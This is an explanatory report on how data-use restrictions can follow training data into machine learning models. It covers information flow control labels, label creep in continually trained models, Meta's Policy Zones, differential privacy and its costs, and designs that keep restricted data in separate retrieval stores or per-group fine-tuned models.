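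## Information flow control: labels that follow data into models

A company can preserve the terms of the clinic notes after the update by recording them on the new checkpoint. *Information flow control* is a security method that does this systematically. Every piece of data has a label, each computation's result gets a label derived from the labels of its inputs, and the system blocks flows that would loosen a restriction.

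Ordinary access control only decides who may open a file. If someone with access copies a paragraph into a new file, the old file's rules don't apply to the copy. Under information flow control, the new file gets the old file's label.

### Ordering the labels

The simplest set of labels is ranked from least to most strict. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), which credits the approach to work by Bell and LaPadula (1973) and Denning (1976), gives the example of untrusted, internal and confidential data. Information may move to a stricter level but not to a less strict one. A result takes the label of its strictest input, so a summary of an internal file and a confidential one is confidential.

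In the running example, a label is the set of purposes for which the company may use some data. One label is stricter than another if it allows only some of the other's purposes, so {support, research} is stricter than {support, research, advertising}. Some labels, such as {support} and {research}, can't be ranked because each allows a purpose the other doesn't.

Labels like these form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two labels have a join and a meet. The join is the loosest label that is at least as strict as both, and the meet is the strictest label that is no stricter than either. For sets of purposes, the join is the intersection, the purposes found in both sets. Three purposes give eight possible labels, from all three purposes at the bottom of the lattice to none at the top.

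The central rule of information flow control is that an output must be at least as restricted as every input. The least restrictive label that satisfies this rule is called the join. When labels list permitted purposes, the join of {support} and {research} is the empty set, so combining two datasets that the company may use for one purpose each can produce a result that it may not use at all. This cannot happen when labels form a ladder from least to most restricted, because the join of two labels is then the stricter one.

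*Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) labels each document with the users who may read it instead of the purposes it may be used for, but the mathematics is the same. A group may see only the documents that every member may read. If Alice and Bob are writing a report with an AI assistant and Charlie joins them, the assistant may have to stop using some documents and cannot gain access to any others.

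### Non-interference

Labels are supposed to achieve *non-interference*, the property that data a user may not access has no effect at all on what that user sees. Wutschitz and colleagues define it for machine learning. Let D be a dataset, U a group of users, and D_U the part of D that every member of U may access. The system f takes a question x, the dataset and the group, and returns an answer that may vary at random. It satisfies non-interference if, for every group U, every question x, every set of answers S and every pair of datasets D and D′:

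D_U = D′_U ⟹ Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S]

If two datasets agree on everything the group may access, the system must give the group each possible answer with the same probability, whichever dataset it used.

Suppose U is the support team, which may access everything in the running example except the clinic notes, and D′ is identical to D except that every patient in the notes has a different disease. If a model trained on D answers some question with "see a doctor" 31% of the time and one trained on D′ does so 30% of the time, the system violates non-interference, even though no customer could learn a diagnosis from the difference.

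Because the definition covers every possible pair of datasets, a comparison like this can prove that a system fails but not that it passes, however many pairs are tested. Proof that it passes has to come from the design, for example from the fact that the system never reads anything outside D_U. Further training shrinks a record's effect but doesn't necessarily bring it to zero, so it can't replace that proof.

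A shared model satisfies the definition for users who may access all its training data. For them D_U is the whole of D, so no data they are barred from seeing can affect their answers. Wutschitz and colleagues conclude that only such users, if there are any, could safely use a model trained on the whole dataset. Letting anyone else use it amounts to declassification, a deliberate loosening of the label. Other designs use separate models or keep private data out of the weights, but a company with one shared set of weights has to restrict who uses the model and for what.

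### The label after each round

The same reasoning gives a rule for repeated training. A company may use a checkpoint for a purpose only if the terms of every dataset behind that checkpoint allow it. Let Pₜ be the set of purposes allowed for the data added in round t, and Aₜ the set allowed for the checkpoint after that round. Then:

Aₜ = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₜ = Aₜ₋₁ ∩ Pₜ

The purposes allowed after a round are those that both the previous checkpoint and the new data allow.

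| Round | New data | Purposes allowed for the new data | Purposes left for the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public text | Support, research, advertising | Support, research, advertising |
| 2 | Support chats | Support, research | Support, research |
| 3 | Clinic notes | Research | Research |
| 4 | Call transcripts | Support | None |

The company needs only the old checkpoint's label and the new data's label to label a new checkpoint, so a program could apply the rule every five hours. But the set of permitted purposes can only shrink or stay the same. If the company had trained on the transcripts first and the clinic notes second, the model would have had no permitted purposes left after two rounds.

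The rule is based on the disputed premise that a limit on data also binds the model. It also works only if someone has listed the purposes correctly, including any the law adds, such as research under the GDPR.

Withdrawal is harder to handle with labels. Wutschitz and colleagues allow labels to change over time and always apply the current one. Once the patient withdraws consent, the company may no longer use her notes for any purpose, so on a strict reading the set of allowed purposes becomes empty for checkpoint 3 and every checkpoint trained from it. The company can avoid this by fixing each label at the time of training. That fits the GDPR's rule that processing done before withdrawal stays lawful, but it assumes that running the model is not a new use of her notes. To apply any later changes, the company needs a list of the datasets behind each checkpoint as well as its label.

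### Label creep

*Label creep* is the tendency of restrictions to spread to more and more derived data until little of it can be used. It can happen fast in a model that learns continuously. Suppose each round has a 1% chance of including some data whose terms rule out advertising. The chance that advertising is still allowed after 100 rounds is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With a five-hour cycle, 100 rounds take about three weeks. Once advertising is ruled out, it stays ruled out as long as each round starts from the previous checkpoint.

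In ordinary software, engineers can limit label creep by working out which inputs affect which outputs. For example, if a program counts the messages in a table, the result depends on the number of rows, not on what anyone wrote. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a language model. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the only current option is to assume that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs, which eventually gives every piece of data the label "everything" and makes the labels useless. The paper suggests replacing hard labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source. These would be more informative but would no longer give a yes or no answer.

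Labels spread furthest when one shared model is trained on all the data. Each update mixes every record into the same weights, so the checkpoint carries the combined label into the next round and passes it to every answer. When a customer asks how to reset a password, the answer from checkpoint 3 carries the research-only label of the clinic notes, although nothing recognisable in it may come from them. Wutschitz and colleagues point out that an answer from such a model can be traced with certainty only to the entire dataset. If the company trains another model on saved answers, that model gets the label too.

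Coarse labels make label creep worse. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for AI agents that joins the labels of all inputs that may have influenced an output and stores the resulting label with the file, so the label lasts between sessions. Flowsh gives a single label to everything from a site such as GitHub, which hosts data from many sources. One restricted source could then determine the label for all the others.

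Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how much a better design can reduce label creep. They simulated groups of AI agents that share tasks of up to 20 tool calls, such as a database search. Some calls bring in sensitive data. An agent that receives such data keeps a strict label from then on and attaches it to everything it sends. They measured harm as the share of tool calls that bring in sensitive data or run under the strict label, since a security policy might block those calls.

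The more direct links there were between agents, the less the label spread, with a correlation of −0.96 across nine layouts. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, a star layout, in which messages pass through one central agent, had a harm score about 5 percentage points above that of an ideal layout. A ring had about 3 points more. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specific agents helped, as did using more agents, though in some layouts the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. No layout stopped the spread, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a way to remove labels.

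Their simulation involves no language model and no training, so its percentages do not apply to model weights. But the mechanism does apply, because a shared model behaves like a single agent that never loses a label. If one agent made all 20 calls and one of them, at a random point, was sensitive, then on average 52.5% of the calls would bring in sensitive data or run under the strict label. A training loop has no fixed end, so the share of its checkpoints with the strict label approaches 100% the longer it runs.

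### Policy Zones at Meta

The main deployed system of this kind is Policy Zones, which Meta built to enforce purpose limits inside the company. Nearly all public information about it comes from Meta's engineers.

Meta had a clear need for such a system. In April 2022 the news site Motherboard published a leaked document by engineers in Facebook's advertising business. *Facebook Doesn't Know What It Does With Your Data* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2022) reports that the document compared users' data to a bottle of ink. As quoted in TechRadar's *Facebook doesn't really know where all your data goes, leak suggests*, the engineers wrote that the company could not confidently make commitments such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose", which is a purpose limit.

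In its first account of Policy Zones, from August 2024, Meta explains the system with an invented rule that banana data may be used for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread. An engineer attaches the annotation BANANA_DATA to a database. When a program reads from that database and writes to a log without the annotation, Policy Zones flags a violation. If the purpose is allowed, the engineer adds the annotation to the log. If it is forbidden, the engineer blocks the flow. If no banana data reaches the log, the engineer can mark the flow as reclassified, which stops the label from spreading. While engineers introduce a new rule, the system can record violations without blocking them. Once the engineers have dealt with all the recorded violations, they switch on enforcement, and the system blocks new ones as they happen.

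*Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025) lists three earlier designs that sounded reasonable but that Meta had to redesign: passing policies automatically from service to service, using a single policy for every privacy requirement, and running the checks at every data store. Meta's 2024 account says complex policies caused trouble partly because annotations from different requirements conflicted once the data was combined. The company now uses simple annotations and keeps the rules for each requirement separate.

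### From a message log to a trained model

In a later account, from July 2025, Meta traces one kind of data into a model. When people send messages, Meta collects data about the messages, such as delivery times, and uses it to train spam filters, among other things. The example does not involve the content of the messages.

The program that logs this data has the annotation MESSAGING_DATA, and a central file lists the purposes that the annotation allows. The log goes into a message queue called Scribe and from there into tables in Meta's data warehouse. At each step, Policy Zones checks that the destination has the annotation too.

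Engineers then derive new tables from the old ones, mostly with queries in the database language SQL. Before a query runs, one program works out which tables it reads and writes, and a second compares the tables' annotations and the query's purpose. If the flow is allowed, the second program issues a cryptographically signed token. The service that controls access to the tables checks this token, so it can base access on the whole flow, not just on whether a person may read a particular table.

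For AI training, the same checks apply to the programs that read and write datasets and models. Each training job has a *model type*, which states its business purpose. In Meta's example, the model type is a spam filter for messages and has the MESSAGING_DATA annotation. The finished model and any intermediate files also get this annotation. Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) describes a similar rule for data from the company's AI glasses, under which a training job starts only if all its training data is permitted for the job's purpose.

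Policy Zones also covers recurring training, in which a job retrieves a finished model from Meta's storage system and continues training it on new data. Because the checks apply to reading models as well as data, the old model should enter the job as another input with its own annotation, which the new model then inherits. This is equivalent to the intersection rule above, although Meta collects restrictions instead of permissions, because a purpose that satisfies every restriction is one that appears in every set of permissions.

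Policy Zones applies the rule before training, however, and this changes the outcome. In the running example, the company would have to declare what each training job is for, and the system would refuse any dataset that doesn't allow that purpose. The company would not end up with a checkpoint 4 that it may not use for anything. It could train three different models:

| Declared purpose | Data the job may use |
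|---|---|
| Support | Public text, support chats, call transcripts |
| Research | Public text, support chats, clinic notes |
| Advertising | Public text |

Each of these models could go through any number of rounds without losing its purpose, but the company would have to train and run three models, none of which learns from all the data.

According to Meta's July 2025 account, the system controls access to millions of datasets and analyses tens of millions of data flows a day, from hundreds of thousands of queries. A single flow may be subject to hundreds of policy requirements. The system also checks trillions of times an hour whether individual users have consented to a use. These checks could keep a person's data out of the next training job after she withdraws her consent, but they don't change models that Meta has already stored.

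### Where the system loses track

Policy Zones can analyse SQL because a query specifies what data it reads and writes. Some jobs in the warehouse run arbitrary code in a general-purpose programming language. Meta calls such code "opaque operators". Its engineers have added checks where this code reads or writes data, but gaps remain, and for some of this processing Meta has gone back to physically separating data by purpose. In 2024, some of its systems still lacked Policy Zones and relied on individual checks written into the code.

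Engineers need to know where data goes before they can decide where to put the controls. Meta (2025) describes how its tools trace the religion that people enter on Facebook Dating, because the company is not allowed to use that information to personalise its other products. One tool compares what goes into a web request with what comes out. If "Buddhist" goes in and "Buddhist" comes out, the match is certain. But if "Catholic" and "Christian" go in and "count: 2" comes out, the tool finds no match and a human reviewer has to decide.

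Training transforms data far more thoroughly than counting does, so comparing the training data with the model's weights would not reveal a connection. Meta's tools instead read the job's configuration, which names the input datasets and the resulting model, and record what the training software loads. This approach is sensible, but it depends on complete records. If an engineer pastes restricted text into a file that has no annotation, the configuration will list only that file, with no sign that it contains restricted text.

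The annotations can also be wrong. Meta's *Privacy Aware Infrastructure in the AI Native Era* (2026) gives the example of a field called "age", which may be a person's age or the number of seconds a computer keeps a temporary file. Fixed rules decide about 85% of such cases, and a language model decides the rest. Personal data that the classifier misses has no protection, and if it marks technical data as personal, the restriction can spread to a whole pipeline. Meta found that one classifier had high overall accuracy because it marked almost everything as not sensitive, but it missed many examples of a rare sensitive category. In a training loop, a label missing from one dataset would also be missing from every later checkpoint.

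The system can also accept human mistakes. Policy Zones normally infers a training job's annotations from its data, provided they do not conflict, but engineers can override the result by hand. They also choose the model type, and a team that gives a broad type to a general-purpose assistant could weaken the check, just as a company weakens a purpose limit by stating a broad purpose.

### Evidence from outside Meta

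There is little independent evidence about Policy Zones. InfoQ (2026) and Tiwari's *Policy Zones* describe the technology from Meta's posts and talks and do not test it. Waye's *Policy Zones* (2025), a university talk by a Meta engineer, is also Meta's account, but it is more candid than most company material. It lists label creep and managing reclassification among the challenges.

The closest thing to an outside assessment covers Meta's whole privacy programme. Under a 2020 settlement with the FTC, Meta must pay for regular assessments by an independent firm. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause* quotes the first report, by the consultancy Protiviti, which covers October 2020 to April 2021. Protiviti found that the foundations of an effective programme were in place but "substantial additional work is required". The FTC's staff considered the gaps a substantial risk to the public. In *Completing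 a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021), Facebook called the same report the first step in a long process and stressed how well it had cooperated with the assessor.

The published version of the FTC's document hides most details, and the assessment is older than all of Meta's posts about Policy Zones. The assessment cannot show whether the system works today, but it is a reason not to rely on Meta's description alone. A later assessor with access to the code could test the system directly, for instance by planting annotated data and checking whether any model without the annotation learns from it.

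The FTC also proposed tightening the settlement to bar Meta from using data from people under 18 for "enriching its own data models and algorithms", even after they turn 18. Meta would have to enforce this purpose limit on training for decades, across every model derived from the data. Meta disputes the FTC's power to reopen the settlement. According to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026), an appeals court revived the company's challenge and returned it to a lower court. The case was still in progress in November 2026, when a lawyer for Meta argued that only the court has authority over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

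### Inside the labelled file

Even a flawless version of Policy Zones would control only the file that holds the model. The label on a checkpoint records which terms came with the data, and the checks can stop a team from deploying the checkpoint for a forbidden purpose. This helps the patient whose notes were in round 3, because support customers can't query checkpoint 3 if the company labels it correctly and enforces the label.

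The label doesn't distinguish between weights. Labelling each weight separately wouldn't help, because the round 3 update uses the clinic notes to change all of them. The rule requires an output to be at least as restricted as every input, so every weight would get the research-only label. The labels could differ only if training had confined each dataset to its own part of the model.

Anyone permitted to use a model can get whatever it can produce. A researcher allowed to use checkpoint 3 might extract the patient's diagnosis from it, and the research label allows the query. The label follows the answer into an email or a spreadsheet only if those programs support it. Similarly, if the company gives the checkpoint to a partner, the label is sent as a line of text and has no effect unless the partner's systems read and enforce it.

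## When a label may be removed: declassification and differential privacy

If labels can only get stricter, label creep will eventually leave a constantly updated model with no permitted use. Every practical label system therefore needs *declassification*, a governed way to remove or loosen labels. Wutschitz and colleagues use labels that list who may read a document, and they define declassification as a controlled expansion of that list. An employee who forwards a file to a colleague who could not open it before is also declassifying it, even if nobody calls it that.

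A privacy team may remove a label because it finds, rightly or wrongly, that the output no longer contains what the label protects. It may also remove a label because it has decided to allow more than before, provided the company made the rule itself. Only the patient can widen her consent, only the clinic can release the company from its contract, and only a legislature can change the law.

### What Meta accepts as grounds

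Meta calls declassification *reclassification*. In Policy Zones, controls determine who may create an annotation, who may attach it to a dataset and who may remove it. The grounds for reclassification vary by annotation. According to Meta, they may include protection by another privacy system that Policy Zones does not recognise, a privacy-preserving transformation such as differential privacy, or routine review by human experts. Safeguards outside Policy Zones control these decisions.

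Meta's original, more complex policy rules covered most exceptions without reclassification, but engineers found it very hard to understand why the system had blocked a flow. When Meta simplified its annotations, it moved the hardest judgments into the reclassification rules, about which it has published little.

Expert review is the most flexible ground for removing a label and probably the least reliable. In the mid-1990s a Massachusetts agency released health data after removing names, addresses and social security numbers. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) recounts how Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, found the governor's medical records using a $20 voter list. Six people in Cambridge shared his date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his postal district.

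A later method, k-anonymity, makes a dataset less precise until every record looks like at least k − 1 others. It can fail after only two releases. In an example from Fioretto and colleagues, a woman appears in two k-anonymous datasets with k = 4. Only one credit score, 613, occurs in her group in both, so combining the datasets reveals her score. A company that deploys a new checkpoint every five hours makes 1,752 releases a year, so it needs a guarantee that still holds after many releases.

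### Differential privacy

A survey can ask people about an illness without learning for certain who has it. Each person flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. People with the illness say yes three-quarters of the time and people without it a quarter of the time, so a yes doesn't prove that a person has the illness. Researchers can still estimate the share of people who have it, p, because the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + p/2.

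Differential privacy generalises this idea. Let M be a procedure that involves chance, such as a training run, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set of outputs S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. In the survey, the largest ratio is three-quarters to one-quarter, or 3, so ε is ln 3, about 1.1. A probability can rise by about 1% when ε is 0.01, grow 2.7-fold when ε is 1, and grow almost 3,000-fold when ε is 8.

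The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for results that break this limit. It should be far below one divided by the number of people, because a procedure that picks one of a million records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001.

To train a model this way, engineers usually change the update step. The program still computes the change that each record would make to the weights, but shrinks any change above a fixed limit down to that limit. It then adds random noise to the sum of the changes before averaging. If the model had a single weight and the limit was 0.2, a clinic note that would have raised the weight by 0.3 could contribute only 0.2, and the noise would make even that hard to detect.

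### From a bound to a looser label

With ε = 0 and δ = 0, a person's record cannot change the probability of any result. Wutschitz and colleagues note that this is equivalent to non-interference, provided that users may access the data they contribute. But a model trained under this condition learns nothing from the records, because one could replace them all, one at a time, without changing the probabilities. Useful private training therefore always reveals some information about the records, and declassification means deciding that a particular ε is small enough.

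Wutschitz and colleagues treat private training as a declassification step once an organisation has agreed on ε. They start from a public model, train it on restricted data with differential privacy, and make the resulting weights available to everyone. In the running example, private training in round 3 would let checkpoint 3 keep checkpoint 2's label, {support, research}, instead of dropping to {research}. The call transcripts in round 4 would then narrow the label to {support}, whereas without private training in round 3 the model would have no permitted use left.

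The mathematics does not determine which ε to accept. Wutschitz and colleagues say that in theory only values up to 1 offer meaningful protection, though values up to 10 have stopped actual attacks. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* reports that early theorists suggested 0.1 or 0.01, while practitioners have preferred 1 to 8, and that Apple faced a backlash over suspicions that it was using 42. The choice is "a social question", as Cynthia Dwork wrote in *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (2011). A company that lets its engineers set ε therefore lets them decide how much of the patients' protection to give up. Meta's account of reclassification does not give a value for ε.

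The guarantee also covers whatever anyone later does with the model, as long as they do not go back to the original data. This property, called post-processing, matters for repeated training because student models, saved soft labels and call transcripts that quote an earlier checkpoint can all carry traces of a patient's notes. If the company trained that checkpoint with differential privacy, the original limit on her notes' influence applies to all of these too. Her withdrawal also becomes less pressing, because the model is already close to one trained without her notes. Certified unlearning tries to achieve the same closeness after training.

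### A year of rounds

Privacy losses add up when a person's data enters training repeatedly. Basic composition adds the ε of every round. If a programmer's data enters each of the 1,752 rounds in a year, and each round has ε = 0.01, the total is 17.52. This gives no protection in practice, because it allows a probability to change by a factor of about 40 million.

Advanced composition gives a much better figure. In any one round, the output may make her participation look more likely or less likely, and over many rounds these effects partly cancel out. A year in which nearly all of them point the same way is so improbable that a small extra δ covers it. For k rounds and an extra allowance of δ′:

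total ε = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With k = 1,752, ε = 0.01 and δ′ = one in a million, the first term is 2.20 and the second is 0.18, so the total is about 2.4. Any δ values from the individual rounds also add up.

| Rounds her data enters in a year | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | No benefit |
| 175 (every tenth round) | 1.75 | 0.71 |
| 1,752 (every round) | 17.52 | 2.4 |

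A patient whose notes enter only round 3 is in the first row, however long the company keeps training. Later rounds use the checkpoint and new data but not her notes, so for her they are post-processing. *Stable-Plastic Subspace Construction for Differentially Private Continual LoRA* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a whole sequence of training tasks. If each record belongs to exactly one task, the total ε is the largest ε of any task, not the sum. Replay breaks this condition because her notes enter training again.

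The proof also assumes a fixed division of the data into rounds. Suppose a company starts a new round after every 100 user actions. If one person had never used the product, every later action would move up a place and the first action of each later round would fall into the round before, so her absence would change every round that followed.

Chan, Shi and colleagues solve this in *Continual Learning With Participation Privacy* (2026) by holding actions back and releasing them in batches of random size, between U and 2U. One missing action then changes at most two neighbouring batches. The guarantee covers the whole series of published checkpoints and their release times, even when users react to earlier versions. The drawback is delay, because U grows in proportion to 1/ε. A company that closes each batch by the clock should not have this particular problem.

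These guarantees protect a single record or action, but information about one person is often in several records. If k records contain it, the bound for that information becomes kε. Suppose the patient's diagnosis is in her own notes, her sister's notes and three call transcripts. A guarantee of ε = 1 per record becomes ε = 5 for the diagnosis, and the factor e^ε rises from 2.7 to 148. Wutschitz and colleagues think it is often unrealistic to assume that people's data is independent. Where people work together, a company may not know which groups share a secret, and software that removes duplicates misses some.

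### What private training costs

An ε of 0.01 per round is far stricter than researchers currently achieve with good results. The best-known private language model is VaultGemma, which has a billion weights and which Google trained from scratch with ε of at most 2. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) compares the model with an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and with the older GPT-2. Scores are in per cent.

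| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate the lag at roughly five years. Differential privacy probably doesn't explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, since VaultGemma was trained on the previous Gemma generation's data. But the researchers found no memorisation when they prompted VaultGemma with excerpts from about a million training samples, whereas all the ordinary Gemma models showed some.

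The guarantee of an ε of at most 2 also applies only to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately, so the general rule for groups gives an ε of 14 for a document with seven copies. The guarantee is also weaker for a long document split over several sequences.

The program adds noise once per batch and then divides by the batch size, so larger batches leave less noise in each update. VaultGemma's training used an average of about 518,000 sequences per update. A company with a few thousand new clinic notes has far fewer records among which to hide each note.

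Private training can also make a model's writing less accurate. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They then had it write articles on the same topics and used software to check each claim against the original. For articles about AI, most of which covered things newer than the model, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary training, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9% before it was trained on any of the articles, so training with ε = 8 brought no measurable gain in accuracy on these topics.

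The privately trained models replaced facts they had failed to learn with made-up ones. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to noise that spreads probability over more of the possible next words, including wrong ones. These models learned a fact only if it recurred several times in the training data. This is a problem for medical research, where the few notes that mention a rare side effect may be the most valuable.

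When a model is trained repeatedly, the loss of accuracy from differential privacy appears later. Liu and colleagues taught an image classifier 20 tasks in succession. With differential privacy at ε = 3, it learned new tasks about as well as it did without it, but forgot them faster. Fifteen tasks later, its accuracy on the first five was 44.2%, compared with 51.2% without differential privacy.

Better methods recover some of the lost accuracy. LoRA stores each update as the product of two small matrices, so adding noise to both creates extra error when the noise terms multiply. Liu and colleagues fix one matrix in advance, using only public weights and earlier updates that are already differentially private, and train the other. On one image dataset, this raised final accuracy from 45.8% to 68.1% at ε = 3, and from standard LoRA's 3.3% to 48.7% at ε = 1. Even ε = 1 is a hundred times looser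 than the 0.01 in the example above. If a programmer's data entered every round at ε = 1, basic composition would give a total ε of 1,752 after a year, and the advanced formula would give an even larger total.

A company can therefore offer a serious guarantee to people whose data it uses once or a few times. To offer the same guarantee to daily users whose every reaction trains the model, it would have to limit how often it uses each person's data. Wutschitz and colleagues similarly note that once the agreed ε is used up, further updates need a larger ε or different users.

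### A use she refused

Suppose a patient lets her notes be used for research but not for insurance. A company nevertheless trains a model for an insurer on the notes of 10,000 patients, using differential privacy with ε = 0.1. Her notes can raise the probability of any result, including a higher premium for her, by at most about 10.5%. She can still object that the company used her notes for something she had ruled out, because adding noise limits what the insurer can learn about her but doesn't change the purpose of the training.

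Dwork's own account supports her, since it shows that differential privacy was never meant to replace a purpose limit. Dwork lists control over what information is used for among several control problems, and says that differential privacy arose to deal with a difficulty that remains "even if all these control problems are solved".

The patients also have a shared interest that ε does not measure. Each patient makes almost no difference to the insurance model, but it would not exist without the group's notes. For all 10,000 patients, the group rule gives an ε of 1,000, which is effectively no limit. Differential privacy allows this by design, because a model that did not depend on the group's notes could not learn anything from them.

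The reply is that individuals have no right to control aggregate findings. Dwork gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. They would have risen whether or not she took part, so the harm came from the finding rather than from her participation. The finding also helps her by prompting her to join a programme to stop smoking. If every participant could veto unwelcome uses of a result, nobody could safely publish one. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) points out that Dwork had never promised protection from harms that participation does not cause. Her 2006 paper said that a bad disclosure could still occur, but that "it will not be the presence of her data that causes it".

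English courts have disagreed about whether patients' consent limits the use of their data once it is anonymised. Source Informatics, a US company, wanted to buy anonymised prescription data to help drug companies market their products. In May 1999, according to CMAJ, the journal of the Canadian Medical Association, the High Court ruled that patients had implicitly consented to the use of their data only for treatment and related purposes, not for sale to drug companies. In December, the Court of Appeal disagreed. According to CMS Law-Now's *Identical Information* (2000), it held that a patient does not own the information on a prescription and has no right to control its use as long as her privacy is not at risk.

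The reply works well for Mary's case but badly for the insurance model. In Mary's case, researchers did what the participants had agreed to, and the insurer used the result. The company, however, processed the notes for the insurer from the start, against an explicit refusal. The prescription patients had not refused, so the Court of Appeal's reasoning does not settle the case of a patient who did. The company could avoid the objection by checking the purpose before training and using differential privacy only to decide how widely it may share the result. *PIMENTO* (2026) describes a system for querying text that combines the two in this way, with written norms determining which data a query may use and differential privacy limiting what the answer reveals.

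By this standard, training with differential privacy would not justify using the clinic notes in round 3 of the running example, because that round trains a model for support as well as research. The company could train a separate research model with differential privacy, publish it, and later use it for support as anyone else could. But it could abuse this route by calling every training run research and reclassifying the result soon afterward.

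A law can close the gap by forbidding the final use as well. The European Health Data Space, an EU law on sharing health records, allows their reuse for research and statistics, though people can opt out at any time without giving a reason. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the law bars reuse for advertising, for excluding people from insurance and for changing their premiums. These bans depend on what someone does with the data, so a small ε would not be a defence.

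## Keeping restricted data in separable parts of a system

Labels and noise are ways of coping with restricted data once it has gone into shared weights. A company can also keep it out of them. It trains a base model only on data that every use allows, and puts each restricted source in a part of its own, such as a store of documents or an extra set of weights. For each use, the software loads the base and the parts whose terms allow that use. In the running example, the company would have four parts:

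| Part | Source | Support | Research | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Public text | On | On | On |
| Chat part | Support chats | On | On | Off |
| Clinic part | Clinic notes | Off | On | Off |
| Call part | Call transcripts | On | Off | Off |

Each use gets the same data as it would with the three models that Policy Zones allows, but the company trains on each source only once. The saving in training grows quickly with the number of sources, because 20 sources have over a million possible combinations but need only 20 parts. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule, which would bar checkpoint 4 from every use, would permit all three of these uses.

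Support answers satisfy non-interference by design if three conditions hold: the base learned only from public text, each part learned only from the base and its own source, and the software selects and weighs the parts without using anything from those that are off. Changing the clinic notes then cannot change any number used to compute a support answer. The third condition is the easiest to break.

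### Retrieving documents at answer time

Retrieval, in which the software adds stored documents to the user's question, keeps restricted text out of the model's weights. The software searches only the documents that the user may read. In Wutschitz and colleagues' version, the answer gets the combined label of the retrieved documents. Changes in permission take effect at the next search.

Wutschitz and colleagues tested this in 2023 with GPT-3, by now a very old model, on two sets of scientific articles. They treated authors as users who could read only their own articles. The model saw the first tenth of an abstract and had to predict the rest. The scores are perplexities, where a perplexity of 10 means roughly that the model is choosing among ten equally likely next words, so lower is better. This comparison covers 50 abstracts from each set:

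| Design | Elsevier articles | arXiv articles |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| One model trained on all the articles | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| A model for each abstract's authors | 8.50 | 10.6 |
| Retrieval from the authors' articles | 8.42 | 8.45 |

The model trained on all the data, regardless of access limits, performed almost no better, so respecting the limits barely affected quality here. But retrieval could find the same article whose abstract the model was predicting. When only the authors' *other* articles were available, perplexity on the full test sets fell from 10.9 to 9.71 for Elsevier and from 12.6 to 10.6 for arXiv. Retrieving articles by a random author gave slightly worse results than retrieving nothing.

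Retrieval suits questions that a few documents can answer. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) argues that training works better than retrieval for picking up a style or a specialist vocabulary, and for learning from a large amount of data at once. Models have since become much better at using long documents, but a researcher looking for a rare side effect across 100,000 clinic notes still can't fit them all into one prompt.

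### A fine-tuned model for each group

A company that wants to train on restricted documents can train a separate model for each group of people who may read them. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) give the rule they use at Microsoft, which lets a user access a fine-tuned model only if that user may read every sensitive document used to tune it. This is the intersection rule for checkpoints, applied to readers instead of purposes.

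If a company tunes a model on all its internal documents, nobody may be allowed to use it, because there may be no one with access to every document. The company therefore has to choose documents and users together. Bhatt and colleagues draw documents on one side and users on the other, with a line from each user to every document that user is allowed to read. They look for a *biclique*, a set of documents and a set of users in which every user has a line to every document. A model tuned only on the documents in a biclique can be used by all the users in it.

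Suppose 100 employees may read 10 documents, and 30 of those employees may also read another 50. One biclique joins the 10 documents to all 100 employees, with 1,000 lines. Another joins all 60 documents to the 30 employees, with 1,800 lines. A model trained on the 60 documents would contain much more information about the company, but the other 70 employees couldn't use it.

Finding the biclique with the most lines is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. As a shortcut, Bhatt and colleagues take each distinct access list as a candidate group, collect all the documents that the whole group may read, add anyone else who may read all of those, and keep the largest result. Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning, which lets companies tune models on their own data. If the administrator names the group in advance, the software only has to check each document's access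 list once.

A model shared by a group is hard to maintain when access rights change. If one of the 30 employees loses access to a document used to train it, she has to stop using the model, or the company has to retrain it without that document. The number of possible groups also roughly doubles with each new user, so ten users can form 1,023 groups.
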